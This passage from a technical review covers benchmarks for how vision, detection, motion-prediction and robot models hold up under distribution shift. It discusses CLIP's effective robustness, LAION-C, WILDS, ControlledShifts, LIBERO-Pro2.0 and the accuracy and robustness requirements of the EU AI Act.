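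To isolate the effect of text, researchers needed captions and class labels for the same images. Many ImageNet pictures came from Flickr, so they recovered the original titles, descriptions and tags of 463,622 training images. For 94% of these, the text included the name of the class. They then trained one model on the captions, as in CLIP, and another with the same image network on the labels. On most shifts, both kinds of model followed roughly the same line, well below OpenAI's CLIP. Starting from the text network of OpenAI's CLIP raised accuracy but not effective robustness. But these models were weak, and the one trained on full captions scored only 31.5% on ImageNet, so the experiment can't rule out that captions matter more in stronger models.

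Fang and colleagues also tried the reverse, keeping web images and removing most of the text. They used YFCC-15M, a collection of about 15 million captioned Flickr pictures on which CLIP training does produce effective robustness. They first trained a network on the pictures alone, teaching it to match two altered copies of the same picture. For the final training step, they used only the 11% of pictures whose caption named exactly one ImageNet class, with that name as an ordinary label. The resulting model scored 35.7% on ImageNet and 18.8% on average on shifted sets. A CLIP model trained on all the captions scored 37.9% and 19.9%, with similar effective robustness.

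Prompts made no real difference either. In more than a hundred experiments with different wordings, some prompts raised effective robustness, but only by lowering accuracy. Random guessing has the same effect. Suppose a model on the invented line, with 76% clean and 63.5% shifted accuracy, starts guessing at random on half of the images. Its scores fall to about 38% and 32%. The line predicts 25% shifted accuracy for a model with 38% clean accuracy, so its effective robustness rises from zero to more than 6 points. Finally, several contrastive methods trained only on ImageNet images showed little or no effective robustness.

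Fang and colleagues concluded that the kind of images in the training data was the main cause. The YFCC experiment is good evidence for this, because the same images gave similar robustness with and without most of the text. For OpenAI's CLIP, the conclusion is an inference, because OpenAI did not release the training images. *Caption supervision enables robust learners* (2022) took the opposite view on the role of text. Even if the images are the cause, they could help either by being more varied or by resembling the test sets.

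### Controlling for accuracy on two datasets

Fang and colleagues still used ImageNet accuracy as the control. In *Effective Robustness against Natural Distribution Shifts for Models with Different Training Data*, Shi, Carlini and colleagues argued that this control is fair only to models trained on ImageNet. They compared models trained on ImageNet with models trained on YFCC, using ImageNetV2 as the shifted test set. The YFCC models looked more robust after controlling for ImageNet accuracy, but the ImageNet models looked more robust after controlling for accuracy on held-out YFCC images. A model has low clean accuracy on data unlike its training data, so its predicted accuracy on ImageNetV2 is also low and easy to exceed.

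Their solution is to predict shifted accuracy from both clean scores. Let x be a model's accuracy on ImageNet and y its accuracy on a test set drawn from the web data:

logit(β(x, y)) = w₁ · logit(x) + w₂ · logit(y) + b

effective robustness = shifted accuracy − β(x, y)

This fits a plane instead of a line. Suppose w₁ and w₂ are both 0.5 and b is −0.6. An ImageNet model scores 80% on ImageNet and 60% on web images, and a web model scores 60% and 80%. The plane predicts 57.3% shifted accuracy for both. If both models score 57.3%, neither is more robust by this measure. To a researcher who looked only at ImageNet accuracy, the web model would appear more robust, because it matches the ImageNet model on shifted images despite scoring 20 points lower on ImageNet.

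Shi and colleagues trained models on ImageNet, on 15 million image-text pairs from LAION (a public web collection), and on mixtures of the two. LAION has no class labels, so they made a web test set by matching captions to ImageNet class names. The table gives average effective robustness in points.

| Shifted test set | ImageNet models, one control | ImageNet models, two controls | LAION models, one control | LAION models, two controls |
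|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNetV2 | −1.21 | +0.05 | +1.42 | −0.03 |
| ImageNet-R | −9.45 | −0.54 | +9.48 | −0.65 |
| ImageNet-Sketch | −7.63 | −0.72 | +8.71 | −1.10 |
| ObjectNet | −1.90 | +1.14 | +4.24 | +1.77 |
| Average | −5.05 | −0.02 | +5.96 | 0.00 |

The ImageNet models score below zero with one control because Shi and colleagues fitted the line to all 107 models together. The LAION models lead by an average of 11 points with one control and by almost nothing with two. In a separate comparison with YFCC models, the YFCC average fell from 2.59 to 0.77. The plane also predicts accuracy much better than the line, with r² rising from 0.22 to 0.98 on ImageNet-R.

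Part of this improvement is automatic. The fit includes the LAION models, and a model's two clean scores largely indicate which dataset it was trained on, so the fitted plane can account for a difference between the groups. Ready-made CLIP models trained on LAION are better evidence because they were not used in the fit. Their average effective robustness fell from 22.6 to 1.3 points. It fell from 38.9 to −1.3 on ImageNet-Sketch and from 39.8 to 7.5 on ImageNet-R.

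The advantage did not disappear with WiSE-FT, which averages the weights of a CLIP model before and after further training on ImageNet. The LAION versions kept an advantage of 4.7 points on average and 10.2 points on ImageNet-Sketch. Shi and colleagues drew no firm conclusion from this because the training distribution of an averaged model is unclear. For the same reason, their method does not work for models with secret training data, including OpenAI's original CLIP.

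A LAION model with a score of zero still recognizes many more drawings than an ImageNet model with the same ImageNet accuracy. The score means that the LAION model's accuracy on web images accounts for the difference. But LAION contains drawings, and a test set held out from it probably does too. If so, the second control already measures some of the ability that ImageNet-Sketch is meant to test.

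### Removing images similar to the test images

To test more directly whether CLIP benefits from familiar images, researchers can remove them from its training data and train it again. Radford and colleagues had looked for test images in CLIP's training data and found that the overlap made little difference to its scores. Mayilvahanan and colleagues looked for close matches as well as copies, measuring similarity with a CLIP network, which assigns similar lists of numbers to images with similar content and style.

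LAION contained near-duplicates of 3.1% of the ImageNet-Sketch images, while ImageNet's training set contained near-duplicates of 0.04%. A CLIP model trained on LAION correctly classified 69% of the drawings that had a near-duplicate in LAION, but 35% of those that had nothing similar there. This gap alone doesn't prove that the near-duplicates helped, because drawings with many close matches online may be typical and easy to classify.

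Mayilvahanan and colleagues therefore made LAION as dissimilar to each test set as ImageNet is. For each test image, they found the most similar ImageNet training image and removed every LAION image that was more similar to the test image than that one. If the closest ImageNet image to a drawing of a dog had a similarity of 0.6, they removed every LAION image with a similarity above 0.6. They then trained CLIP from scratch on the remaining images. The full training set, which included ImageNet, had 201 million images.

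| Images removed from the training set | Number removed | ImageNet | ImageNet-Sketch | ImageNet-R |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 68.7% | 50.2% | 72.9% |
| Those too similar to ImageNet-Sketch | 8.3 million | 68.3% | 44.8% | 69.4% |
| Those too similar to ImageNet-R | 5.7 million | 68.7% | 46.9% | 69.5% |
| Those too similar to any of six test sets | 12.4 million | 68.1% | 44.1% | 67.9% |

Removing the most similar images lowered the model's accuracy on ImageNet-Sketch by about five points. It still scored about 31 points more than the 14% predicted for an ImageNet network of equal clean accuracy, so close matches explain only a small part of CLIP's advantage. But the experiment left many other drawings in the training set. CLIP could still have learned to recognize sketches of dogs, for example, by combining what it learned from sketches of cats and photographs of dogs. Mayilvahanan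 and colleagues mentioned this possibility but did not resolve it.

### Removing a whole style

Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024), in *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization*, took up that question by removing the style altogether. They sorted 19,000 LAION images by hand into photographs, renditions (such as drawings, paintings and graphics with simplified textures) and ambiguous cases, then used these labels to train classifiers to sort the rest of a 200-million-image version of LAION. They kept only images classified at a confidence level where the classifier had been right 98% of the time on validation images. This left 57 million photographs and 16 million renditions. They also cleaned the test sets, because even ImageNet-R contains some photographs.

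By their count, at least 11 million renditions remained after the earlier removal of similar images. The next table shows how CLIP scored when they trained it without renditions. Each training set has 57 million images, and the scores are averages over five photographic test sets and seven rendition sets.

| Training images | Accuracy on photographs | Accuracy on renditions |
|---|---|---|
| Photographs only | 39.7% | 17.8% |
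| Photographs, with 13 million replaced by renditions | 39.0% | 40.8% |
| Random sample of LAION | 37.0% | 39.6% |

When trained without renditions, CLIP lost more than half of its accuracy on them but none of its accuracy on photographs. The photographs-only set also differs from a random sample in other ways, such as leaving out many ambiguous images. However, putting renditions back (middle row) restored the lost accuracy, so their absence was probably the main cause.

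The 2023 and 2024 results are compatible. CLIP can do well on a test drawing without a close match in its training data, but only if that data includes many drawings. ImageNet-R and ImageNet-Sketch are therefore seriously flawed as tests of how a web-trained model handles an unfamiliar style, because the model has already seen the style in training.

Mayilvahanan and colleagues overstated their case when they wrote that web-scale training "merely creates the illusion of OOD generalization". An accuracy of 17.8% is well above chance, and they also found that models trained on more photographs needed far fewer renditions to reach a given accuracy on renditions, so some of what models learn from photographs carries over to renditions. Their models were also small by the standards of web training. The relative loss stayed about the same from 4 million to 57 million images, so a similar loss at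 larger scale is plausible, but they did not test billions of images.

Renditions also don't explain CLIP's results on unusual photographs. On ImageNetV2, ObjectNet and ImageNet-A together, models trained only on web photographs had about the same effective robustness, measured against ImageNet accuracy, as models trained on all of LAION. Web photographs may be more varied than ImageNet's, or more like the ones in these test sets. This is hard to test by removing a style from the training data, because nobody can say exactly which photographs share ImageNet-A's style.

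### LAION-C

ImageNet-C has the same problem. Li, Klein and colleagues (2025), in *LAION-C*, argued that most of its corruptions are no longer out-of-distribution for web-trained models. They designed six distortions so artificial that they should hardly ever occur online:

- mosaic: small pictures of similar color replace the tiles of the image
- glitched: parts of the image slide sideways and the color channels separate
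- vertical lines: short, bent line segments redraw the image
- geometric shapes: 150 to 1,000 circles, squares and stars cover it
- stickers: 100 to 1,200 small patches from other photographs cover it
- luminance checkerboard: neighboring squares become much lighter or darker

Li and colleagues applied each distortion at five strengths to 4,368 ImageNet validation photographs, producing 131,040 test images. They tested 58 vision models. The photographs were sorted into just 16 broad classes, such as dog, boat and chair, which also made it practical to test people.

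The LAION-C paper gives three kinds of evidence that ImageNet-C is closer to web data than LAION-C is. First, searching LAION for the names of ImageNet-C's corruptions easily turned up similar pictures. Second, models do much better on a 16-class version of ImageNet-C than on LAION-C. Third, the Fréchet inception distance (FID) from LAION was about 40 for ImageNet-C and about 70 for LAION-C. FID compares the averages and spreads of the features that a network extracts from two sets of images.

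The difference in difficulty is the weakest of the three pieces of evidence, because a test can be hard without being unfamiliar. At the highest strength, the stickers and shapes hide more than 90% of the object, which would make it hard for any viewer to recognize. Mintun and colleagues had avoided this ambiguity by matching ImageNet-C-bar to ImageNet-C in difficulty. The search shows that familiar corruptions exist in LAION but not how common they are. The FID is better evidence, though it compares whole collections and could miss a small group of web images that look like LAION-C. All three support the claim, and together they make it likely.

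LAION-C also separates strong models better than ImageNet-C does. As the corruptions get stronger, average accuracy stays near or above 60% on ImageNet-C but falls steeply on LAION-C. Among 40 models with at least 60% accuracy on ImageNet-C, the rankings on the two benchmarks had a Kendall correlation of 0.66, so about five out of six pairs of models come in the same order on both.

Li and colleagues report raw accuracy, so clean accuracy again confounds their comparisons. Clean accuracy doesn't explain all the differences between models, though. Two medium-sized vision transformers score 85.5% and 85.4% on ImageNet but 47.1% and 36.4% on LAION-C. The first was trained on a larger version of ImageNet and the second on two billion LAION images. They also divide images into patches of different sizes, so this pair can't show that web data is worse, but it does show that web training doesn't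 guarantee a high score.

### People and models on LAION-C

A low score on LAION-C would mean little if the distortions had destroyed the information in the images. Li and colleagues checked whether they had by training a large vision transformer, ViT-H, on more than 336,000 other ImageNet pictures with the same six distortions. They also tested 19 people in a laboratory, in 11,400 trials altogether. Each person saw an image for 2.5 seconds and then had two seconds to click on one of 16 icons. The table includes EVA-02, one of the two best models.

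| Distortion | ViT-H | ViT-H trained on the distortions | EVA-02 | Best person | Average person |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mosaic | 45.2% | 80.6% | 53.6% | 58.0% | 50.8% |
| Vertical lines | 51.2% | 93.6% | 58.2% | 55.3% | 43.6% |
| Glitched | 69.8% | 96.8% | 78.2% | 78.7% | 71.0% |
| Luminance checkerboard | 88.2% | 97.8% | 93.6% | 63.4% | 53.1% |
| Geometric shapes | 64.4% | 89.8% | 76.4% | 40.4% | 34.3% |
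| Stickers | 24.6% | 67.4% | 40.6% | 35.7% | 29.1% |
| Average | 57.3% | 87.7% | 66.8% | 55.2% | 47.0% |

After the extra training, ViT-H's average rose by about 30 points, so most of the images still contain enough information to classify them. As with ImageNet-C, a score from a model trained on the test distortions is not evidence of robustness, so Li and colleagues ask others not to train on LAION-C except for analysis.

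The best models match or beat the best people. On mosaic, glitched and vertical lines, the gap between EVA-02 and the best person is less than five points. Each participant saw about 300 images per distortion, which leaves a margin of error of five or six points, so these three results are close to a tie. On the other three distortions, the best models are clearly ahead. The 55.2% for the "best person" averages the best result on each distortion. No single person achieved it, because each participant saw only two of the six distortions.

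This is a large change from the noisy pictures of 2017, on which people beat VGG-16 by 31 points. An ordinary ResNet-50 still averages only 19.9% on LAION-C. But the models do not seem to succeed in the way people do. Li and colleagues measured whether people and models make mistakes on the same images with error consistency:

κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

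Two viewers agree on an image when both are right or both are wrong. If each is right 60% of the time, they should agree on 52% of images by chance. If they actually agree on 68%, κ is (0.68 − 0.52) / (1 − 0.52), or 0.33. Between people and models, κ was never much above 0.4. Li and colleagues suspect that models recognize heavily covered objects partly from visible bits of background, so part of the models' lead may come from a spurious correlation that LAION-C does not penalize.

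Two general-purpose models that can answer questions about images, GPT-4o (54.1%) and Gemini 1.5 Pro (50.2%), came close to the best people's average. More recent tests show that such models can still lose a lot of accuracy under a shift. On *OODBench* (2026), a different benchmark, GPT-4o scored 86.7% on in-distribution items and 74.9% and 58.9% on two shifted sets. The last score is poor because the published precision and recall imply a yes-or-no test, where guessing would score 50%. However, GPT-4o dates from 2024 and is several generations behind the leading models of late 2026.

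### Is an unfamiliar distortion worth testing?

A corruption that is common in practice is probably also common on the web, so one rare enough to be new to a web-trained model will seldom matter to a user. The same objection applies to ImageNet-C-bar. ImageNet-C at least imitates real weather and bad lenses, so its fog score is useful to a carmaker even if the model saw many foggy photographs in training.

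Li and colleagues defend LAION-C as a stand-in for challenges that nobody has thought of yet. This is a reasonable purpose, because a deployed model will eventually meet something that its training data did not cover. In an early example from OpenAI, CLIP scored only 88% on the simple handwritten digits of MNIST, where people score 99.75%. OpenAI presented this as a failure on images outside CLIP's training data. But using LAION-C for this purpose relies on the assumption that a model that copes with stickers and glitches will also cope with a new medical scanner. Researchers could test this by checking whether, among models of equal clean accuracy, those with higher LAION-C scores also do better on new natural shifts.

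## 2019 to 2026: adoption beyond image classification

In most of the tests so far, a model names the main object in a photograph. A driverless car has to find every pedestrian and predict where each one will go, and a robot has to pick things up. From 2019, researchers built robustness tests for tasks like these. As in the ImageNet work, they measured a clean score and a shifted one, but they combined the two in different ways, and the choice often decides which model looks most robust.

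### Object detection under corruptions

An object detector draws a box around each object in a picture and names it. Its usual score, average precision (AP), is high when the boxes fit well and the detector finds most objects with few false alarms. Michaelis, Mitzkus and colleagues (2019), in *Benchmarking Robustness in Object Detection*, applied ImageNet-C's 15 corruptions at five severities to three detection datasets: PASCAL VOC and COCO, which show everyday objects, and Cityscapes, which shows streets. They kept the rule against training on the test corruptions. They did not keep the reference network that mCE needs, and used two simpler measures:

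mean performance under corruption (mPC) = AP averaged over all corruption types and severities

relative performance under corruption (rPC) = mPC / clean AP

Anyone who submits a detector must report clean AP, mPC and rPC, and the benchmark ranks detectors by mPC. The table shows why the choice of ranking measure matters. Michaelis and colleagues trained Faster R-CNN separately on ordinary COCO images, on style-transferred copies, and on both.

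| Training pictures | Clean AP | mPC | Drop | rPC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 36.3 | 18.2 | 18.1 | 50.2% |
| Repainted | 21.5 | 14.1 | 7.4 | 65.6% |
| Both | 34.6 | 20.4 | 14.2 | 58.9% |

The detector trained only on repainted pictures ranks last by mPC but first by both the drop in AP and rPC. Training on both original and repainted pictures is better for almost any user. The clearest evidence comes from Cityscapes, where this training left clean AP almost unchanged (36.3 against 36.4) and raised mPC from 12.2 to 17.2.

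Michaelis and colleagues present rPC as a way to separate better handling of corruptions from higher clean performance, but their results show that it does this imperfectly. When they gave Faster R-CNN four increasingly strong image networks, clean AP rose from 36.3 to 41.3, while the drop under corruption stayed between 17.6 and 18.1 points. Because a similar drop is a smaller share of a higher score, rPC rose from 50.2% to 56.6%. Comparing detectors with nearly equal clean scores avoids this problem. Cascade R-CNN with a ResNet-50 scored 40.4 on clean images and 20.1 on corrupted ones, while Faster R-CNN with a larger ResNeXt-101 scored 40.1 and 22.3. Clean performance can't explain that two-point lead on corrupted images, so the stronger image network probably does help with corruptions.

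Training on repainted images also helped somewhat in real conditions. On BDD100K, a set of driving videos, a detector trained on ordinary daytime images scored 30.0 by day and 21.5 at night. Adding repainted images to the training data left the daytime score at 30.0 and raised the night score to 22.5. Rain had almost no effect on either detector, but Michaelis and colleagues note that many of the "rainy" images show only wet roads.

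### RobustBench's corruption leaderboard

*RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020) set up public leaderboards mainly for adversarial robustness, with an additional track for corruptions. That track uses CIFAR-10-C, and the paper also lists CIFAR-100 and ImageNet. In May 2022, Croce and colleagues added ImageNet-3DCC. Its corruptions take the geometry of the scene into account, as Wang and colleagues explain, so blur can depend on how far away an object is.

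The corruption score is plain accuracy averaged over corruption types and severities, with clean accuracy in a separate column. The score is not adjusted for a reference model's performance or for clean accuracy, so a network can rank higher just by becoming more accurate. The leaderboard marks entries that used extra training data, because extra data gives a clear advantage on both scores. The maintainers also rerun each evaluation. Rerunning matters less for corruptions than for adversarial attacks, where a weak attack can make a network look robust until someone finds a stronger one.

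### WILDS: shifts from real applications

Koh, Sagawa and colleagues (2020) argued in *WILDS* that artificial shifts and combinations of unrelated datasets do not show how well models handle the shifts that occur in deployment. They worked with specialists to assemble ten datasets in which each example belongs to a domain, such as a hospital, a camera or a user. Some datasets test models on domains absent from training, others score models on whichever domain seen in training they handle worst, and several combine the two.

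The table gives six of the ten, all for ordinary training. The wildlife score, macro F1, balances missed animals against false identifications and counts rare species as much as common ones.

| Dataset and shift | Measure | Source of the ID score | ID | OOD | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| iWildCam: new camera traps | macro F1 | new photographs from the training cameras | 47.0 | 31.0 | 16.0 |
| Camelyon17: new hospital | accuracy | new patches from the training hospitals | 93.2 | 70.3 | 22.9 |
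| FMoW: satellite images from later years | accuracy in the worst region | model also trained on later years | 48.6 | 32.3 | 16.3 |
| GlobalWheat: wheat fields on new continents | accuracy | model also trained on those fields | 63.3 | 49.6 | 13.7 |
| CivilComments: comments that mention different groups of people | accuracy in the worst group | average over all comments | 92.2 | 56.0 | 36.2 |
| Amazon: reviews by new users | accuracy for the user at the 10th percentile | average over all reviews | 71.9 | 53.8 | 18.1 |

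Each dataset has a fixed, official split. In Camelyon17, the tumor dataset, models train on three hospitals, developers choose their settings on a fourth, and the final score comes from a fifth. Separating the development and test domains addresses a weakness of ImageNet-C, whose development corruptions closely resemble some of the test corruptions. Most datasets also include held-out examples from the training domains. Koh and colleagues ask developers to use the final test set only after making their choices, and to report both ID and OOD scores.

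The gaps in the table do not show how often real shifts lower performance, because Koh and colleagues included only datasets with a large gap and left out several realistic shifts where they found little or none. One of these used BDD100K, the driving data on which Michaelis and colleagues' detector lost more than a quarter of its score at night. Koh and colleagues tested models on the easier task of identifying which kinds of object appear in the picture, and found no substantial drop across weather, time or place. How much a shift lowers performance can therefore depend on the task, even in the same videos.

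Koh and colleagues also tried three new methods that use the domain labels in training, including the IRM method from DomainBed. One of them raised worst-group accuracy on CivilComments from 56.0% to 70.0%, but on the other datasets the methods mostly did no better than ordinary training and sometimes did much worse. Koh and colleagues see this as consistent with Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz's results.

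### Choosing the ID comparison

The most common way to measure a gap is to test one model on held-out data from the training domain and on data from the new domain. But the new examples may be harder, as with ImageNetV2, so Koh and colleagues argue that the comparison should keep the test examples fixed and change the training data. Ideally, a second model would train only on the new domain, but there is seldom enough labelled data for that. Their "mixed-to-test" comparison instead moves some of the new domain's examples into the second model's training set and tests both models on the rest.

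GlobalWheat shows how much this changes. A model has to find every wheat head, the spike that carries the grain, in photographs taken from above. For each photograph,

accuracy = correct boxes / (correct boxes + missed heads + false boxes)

If a photograph has 40 heads and the model draws 38 boxes, of which 30 are correct, its accuracy is 30 / (30 + 10 + 8), or 62.5%. Koh and colleagues average this accuracy within each photo session and then across sessions, so that a session with 200 photographs doesn't outweigh one with 17.

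The training images come from Europe and the test images from North America and Australia. A model trained on the European images scores 77.1% on other European images and 51.2% on the full test set, a gap of 25.9 points. Part of this gap may arise because wheat grows more densely in some regions, which makes the heads harder to tell apart. Koh and colleagues therefore split each test session at random into two halves, used one half to replace an equal number of European images in the training set, and tested on the other half.

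| Training images | Test images | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Europe | Europe | 77.1% |
| Europe and half of the new regions' images | the other half | 63.3% |
| Europe | the same half | 49.6% |

The first and last rows differ by 27.5 points. About half of this difference (13.7 points) remains when the test images are the same, and Koh and colleagues report this part as the effect of the shift. The other 13.8 points separate two models that were each trained on images like their test images, so this part is probably due largely to harder photographs.

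The even split is only an estimate. New-region images made up about a quarter of the mixed training set, and a model trained with more of them might score above 63.3%, which would make the effect of the shift larger. But both halves of a session show the same field at about the same time, so the mixed model was trained on nearly the same plants it was tested on. That makes the test easier than if it had been trained on other fields in the same country.

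The comparison also changes which sites look worst affected. The European model trailed the mixed model by 18.7 points at one session in Maricopa, Arizona (16.0% against 34.7%), and by 24.4 points at one in Kansas (48.9% against 73.3%). By this measure the shift did more harm in Kansas, although the European model's raw scores alone would suggest far more harm in Maricopa. The Maricopa photographs were hard for both models, with strong contrast and wheat heads hidden under leaves. In Saskatoon, Canada, the two models were almost level (77.1% and 78.3%).

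The hospital data give a similar result. Koh and colleagues moved one of the test hospital's ten slides into the training set, which raised accuracy on the other nine from 71.0% to 82.9%. This 11.9-point gap is about half the 22.9 points in the main table. It is probably too low because one slide is very little to learn from, and it is imprecise because accuracy varied widely between training runs. The 22.9-point loss is not typical of a new hospital, because Koh and colleagues chose the test hospital whose images looked most unlike the others. The same models scored 84.9% on the fourth hospital, only 8.3 points below their ID score, though this somewhat understates the loss because the fourth hospital was used to decide when to stop training.

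A dataset that Koh and colleagues rejected shows why such a check is needed. It records pedestrians whom New York police stopped on suspicion of carrying a weapon, and the task is to predict whether they had one. Models did much worse for Black and Hispanic pedestrians, even though these groups made up more than 90% of the stops, and training a model on them alone did not reduce the disparity. Koh and colleagues concluded that the cause was noisier records for these groups, possibly due to biased policing, rather than too little training data. A method for handling distribution shift would therefore not have solved the problem.

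For CivilComments and Amazon, the ID score is an average and the OOD score is for a badly served group or user, so part of the gap between them would exist without any shift. If a model's true accuracy were 72% for every user and each had written 75 test reviews, chance alone would put the user at the 10th percentile at about 65%. Salaudeen and colleagues later used OODSelect to find another kind of failure that average accuracy hides in CivilComments and Camelyon17.

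### ControlledShifts: predicting how road users move

WILDS leaves each dataset with its own measure. Navarro, Ortega-Kral and colleagues (2026), in *CONTROLLEDSHIFTS*, tried to give one field a common scale. Their models watch a few seconds of traffic and predict where vehicles and people will go next. Instead of collecting new data, Navarro and colleagues took about 45,000 recorded scenes from the Waymo Open Motion Dataset and divided them in three ways, each time holding back an unusual part for testing:

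- BackgroundAgents holds back the 15% of scenes with the most road users who are irrelevant to the car's decisions, and deletes those road users from the test scenes.
- EgoSafeShift holds back the 15% with the highest danger scores for the car.
- Environments holds back scenes whose road layout differs most clearly from the rest, mainly long straight roads.

A fourth, random division serves as the comparison without a shift. Every model trains separately on each division, and Navarro and colleagues measure its errors on "seen" scenes, which resemble the training data, and on the "unseen" ones they held back. For each type of error they calculate

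ratio = reference model's error / model's error

score = √( ratio on seen scenes × ratio on unseen scenes )

and average the score over five error measures. There are two versions. For quality, the reference is a naive predictor that knows only the car's own path and nothing about the map or other traffic. For stability, it is the same model trained and tested on the random division. A score above 1 means smaller errors than the reference.

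One EgoSafeShift measure is the distance between the true end point of a path and the nearest of six predicted end points. On this measure, the Wayformer model's error is 2.113 meters on seen scenes and 2.356 on unseen ones, and the naive predictor's errors are 10.961 and 11.294. Dividing the naive predictor's errors by Wayformer's gives 5.19 and 4.79, so Wayformer's quality is √(5.19 × 4.79), or 4.99. On the random division, Wayformer's errors are 2.306 and 2.327. Dividing these by its errors on seen and unseen scenes gives 1.09 and 0.99, so its stability is √(1.09 × 0.99), or 1.04.

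The next table averages the published scores over the three shifted divisions.

| Model | Quality | Stability |
|---|---|---|
| Wayformer | 2.80 | 0.95 |
| AutoBot | 2.28 | 0.84 |
| MTR | 2.24 | 0.99 |
| SceneTransformer | 1.76 | 0.97 |
| Naive predictor | 1.00 | 1.03 |

Navarro and colleagues describe the quality and stability rankings as nearly opposite. The naive predictor ranks last for quality and first for stability. This is a familiar problem, since a weak model's score has little room to fall. Reporting both scores at least makes the problem visible.

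The worked example shows another flaw in the stability score. Wayformer's error grew by 11.5% from seen to unseen scenes, yet its stability is above 1. Removing the dangerous scenes from the training division made the seen scenes easier, and the improvement there more than offset the loss on the unseen ones. The naive predictor's best stability score, 1.19 on Environments, has a similar cause. Its errors were smaller on both the seen and unseen scenes of that division, presumably because the roads were easier to predict. Koh and colleagues' remedy of testing the model from the random division on the same unseen scenes, excluding any it trained on, would work here too. Quality is less affected because the naive predictor is tested on the same scenes.

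Averaging five error measures can also hide the one that matters most for safety. Wayformer has the highest quality score, but on EgoSafeShift's unseen scenes, 6.6% of its cases included a predicted path that came within 25 centimeters of another road user's real path, compared with 5.3% for the naive predictor. AutoBot had the lowest rate, 3.2%, although its rate rose by 45% from seen to unseen scenes, compared with 27% for Wayformer.

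### LIBERO-Pro2.0: robots and changes during a run

A photograph doesn't change while a classifier looks at it, but a robot's surroundings can change while it works. *LIBERO-Pro2.0* (2026) separates these cases. It builds on LIBERO, a set of simulated tabletop tasks such as putting a can of soup in a basket, on which many robot policies (the programs that choose a robot's movements) now succeed almost every time. The benchmark has 22 static shifts, which are in place before the robot starts and stay fixed, and 20 runtime shifts, which begin during the run. A basket may stand in a new place from the beginning, for example, or move when the robot is halfway there. For each kind of shift,

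drop = success rate without shifts − average success rate under shifts

The paper gives the drop with a minus sign. The table shows six of the 17 policies tested.

| Policy | No shift | Static shifts | Drop | Runtime shifts | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0 | 63.8% | 38.6% | 25.1 | 35.3% | 28.4 |
| π0.5 | 93.3% | 66.7% | 26.6 | 73.8% | 19.5 |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 97.1% | 58.9% | 38.2 | 64.6% | 32.5 |
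| MolmoAct2 | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 | 76.9% | 20.3 |
| FastWAM | 97.8% | 55.9% | 41.8 | 70.1% | 27.6 |
| LingBot-VA | 98.5% | 68.7% | 29.7 | 81.8% | 16.7 |

Across all 17 policies, success rates drop by an average of about 32 points under static shifts and 26.5 under runtime shifts. FastWAM beats π0.5 without shifts but loses to it under both kinds. Comparing OpenVLA-OFT with MolmoAct2 is more informative because their success rates without shifts are practically equal. MolmoAct2's success rate is about 12 points higher under both kinds of shift, which a higher starting score can't explain.

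Some shifts are harder when they are present from the start, and others when they happen during the run. LingBot-VA succeeded in 56.7% of runs when the target container stood in a new place from the start, but in 29.2% when it moved during the run. With camera changes, it succeeded in 6.3% of runs when the change was present from the start and in 60.8% when it happened during the run. This may be because a later change gives the robot some time to work with the familiar view.

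Much of the runtime loss also seems avoidable. When the researchers made the robot pause after a disturbance, four of the five policies recovered to within four points of their success rate without shifts. The fifth, OpenVLA-OFT, got worse by 15.7 points. For the other four, acting at the wrong moment may be a bigger problem than misunderstanding the changed scene.

*LIBERO-Pro2.0* reports that five policies each succeeded in at least 69.6% of runs under certain single shifts, but in only 9% to 13% when two or three of these shifts occurred together. It presents this as evidence that policies can be robust to shifts separately without being robust to them in combination. However, all five policies, though quite different, scored close to 12.5%, which is what a policy would score if it always succeeded at one of the eight test tasks and always failed at the other seven. The combined shifts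 may therefore have made most of the tasks impossible or nearly so. Testing whether a person steering the robot can still complete them would help settle this.

LIBERO-Pro2.0 also departs from ImageNet-C's rule on training data. It provides 39,390 training runs with the same kinds of shift as the test, though on different tasks. After π0.5 trained on a small set of such runs, its average success over five kinds of shift rose from 47.9% to 70.1% on new tasks. More than two thirds of the gain came from tests with obstacles in the robot's path, where success rose from 19.8% to 96.3%. Like a gain from training on the test corruptions, this one is weak evidence of robustness to disturbances missing from the training runs.

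### How the reporting rule changes the ranking

None of these benchmarks ranks models by effective robustness. A line fitted to only five models, as in ControlledShifts, would mean little. The table compares the ranking rules they use and adds a worst-group ranking calculated from LIBERO-Pro2.0's published scores for six categories of static shift.

| Rule | Used by | A ranking that depends on it |
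|---|---|---|
| Raw shifted score | detection benchmark (mPC), RobustBench | The detector trained on repainted COCO pictures comes last of three. |
| Drop | WILDS, LIBERO-Pro2.0 | π0 comes first of 17 under static shifts, but 16th by raw score. |
| Ratio | detection benchmark (rPC) | The repainted-picture detector comes first of three, while π0 would fall to about 13th of 17. |
| Normalised score | ControlledShifts | AutoBot comes second of five against the naive predictor and last against itself. |
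| Worst group | several WILDS datasets | X-VLA, fifth by average on static shifts, would come first with 42.1% in its worst category. MolmoAct2, first by average, scores zero in one. |

The raw score suits a buyer who knows which shifts to expect, while the worst-group score suits a buyer who can't accept failure in any single condition. The drop, the ratio and the stability score all require an in-distribution score measured on comparable examples.

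### Accuracy and robustness in the EU AI Act

European law requires accuracy and robustness separately. Under Article 15 of the EU AI Act, passed in 2024, high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring or medical devices, must maintain "an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness, and cybersecurity" throughout their lifetime. Providers must state the accuracy level and the metrics behind it in the instructions for use. Systems must also be as resilient as possible to errors, faults and inconsistencies in the system or its surroundings, a broader requirement than robustness to distribution shift. A provider that reports only high average accuracy on clean data would give no evidence of robustness. The article sets no threshold or formula for either property, and leaves it to the European Commission to encourage benchmarks and measurement methods. The standards bodies CEN and CENELEC are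 responsible for writing the technical standards. The original Act set August 2, 2026 as the starting date for most high-risk systems. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing this to December 2027 at the latest for uses such as hiring, and to August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

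## 2022 to 2026: language and multimodal models

Researchers can tell which images are new to an ImageNet network because it was trained on a known set of photographs. Large language models are trained on vast amounts of text, much of it from the web, and their developers often keep the details secret. That text may include the questions and answers of a public test, a problem called contamination. Tests of CLIP had a similar problem because it learned from web images. If nobody knows which test sets are in-distribution, there is no clean accuracy from which to calculate effective robustness.

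### The worst result over small rewordings

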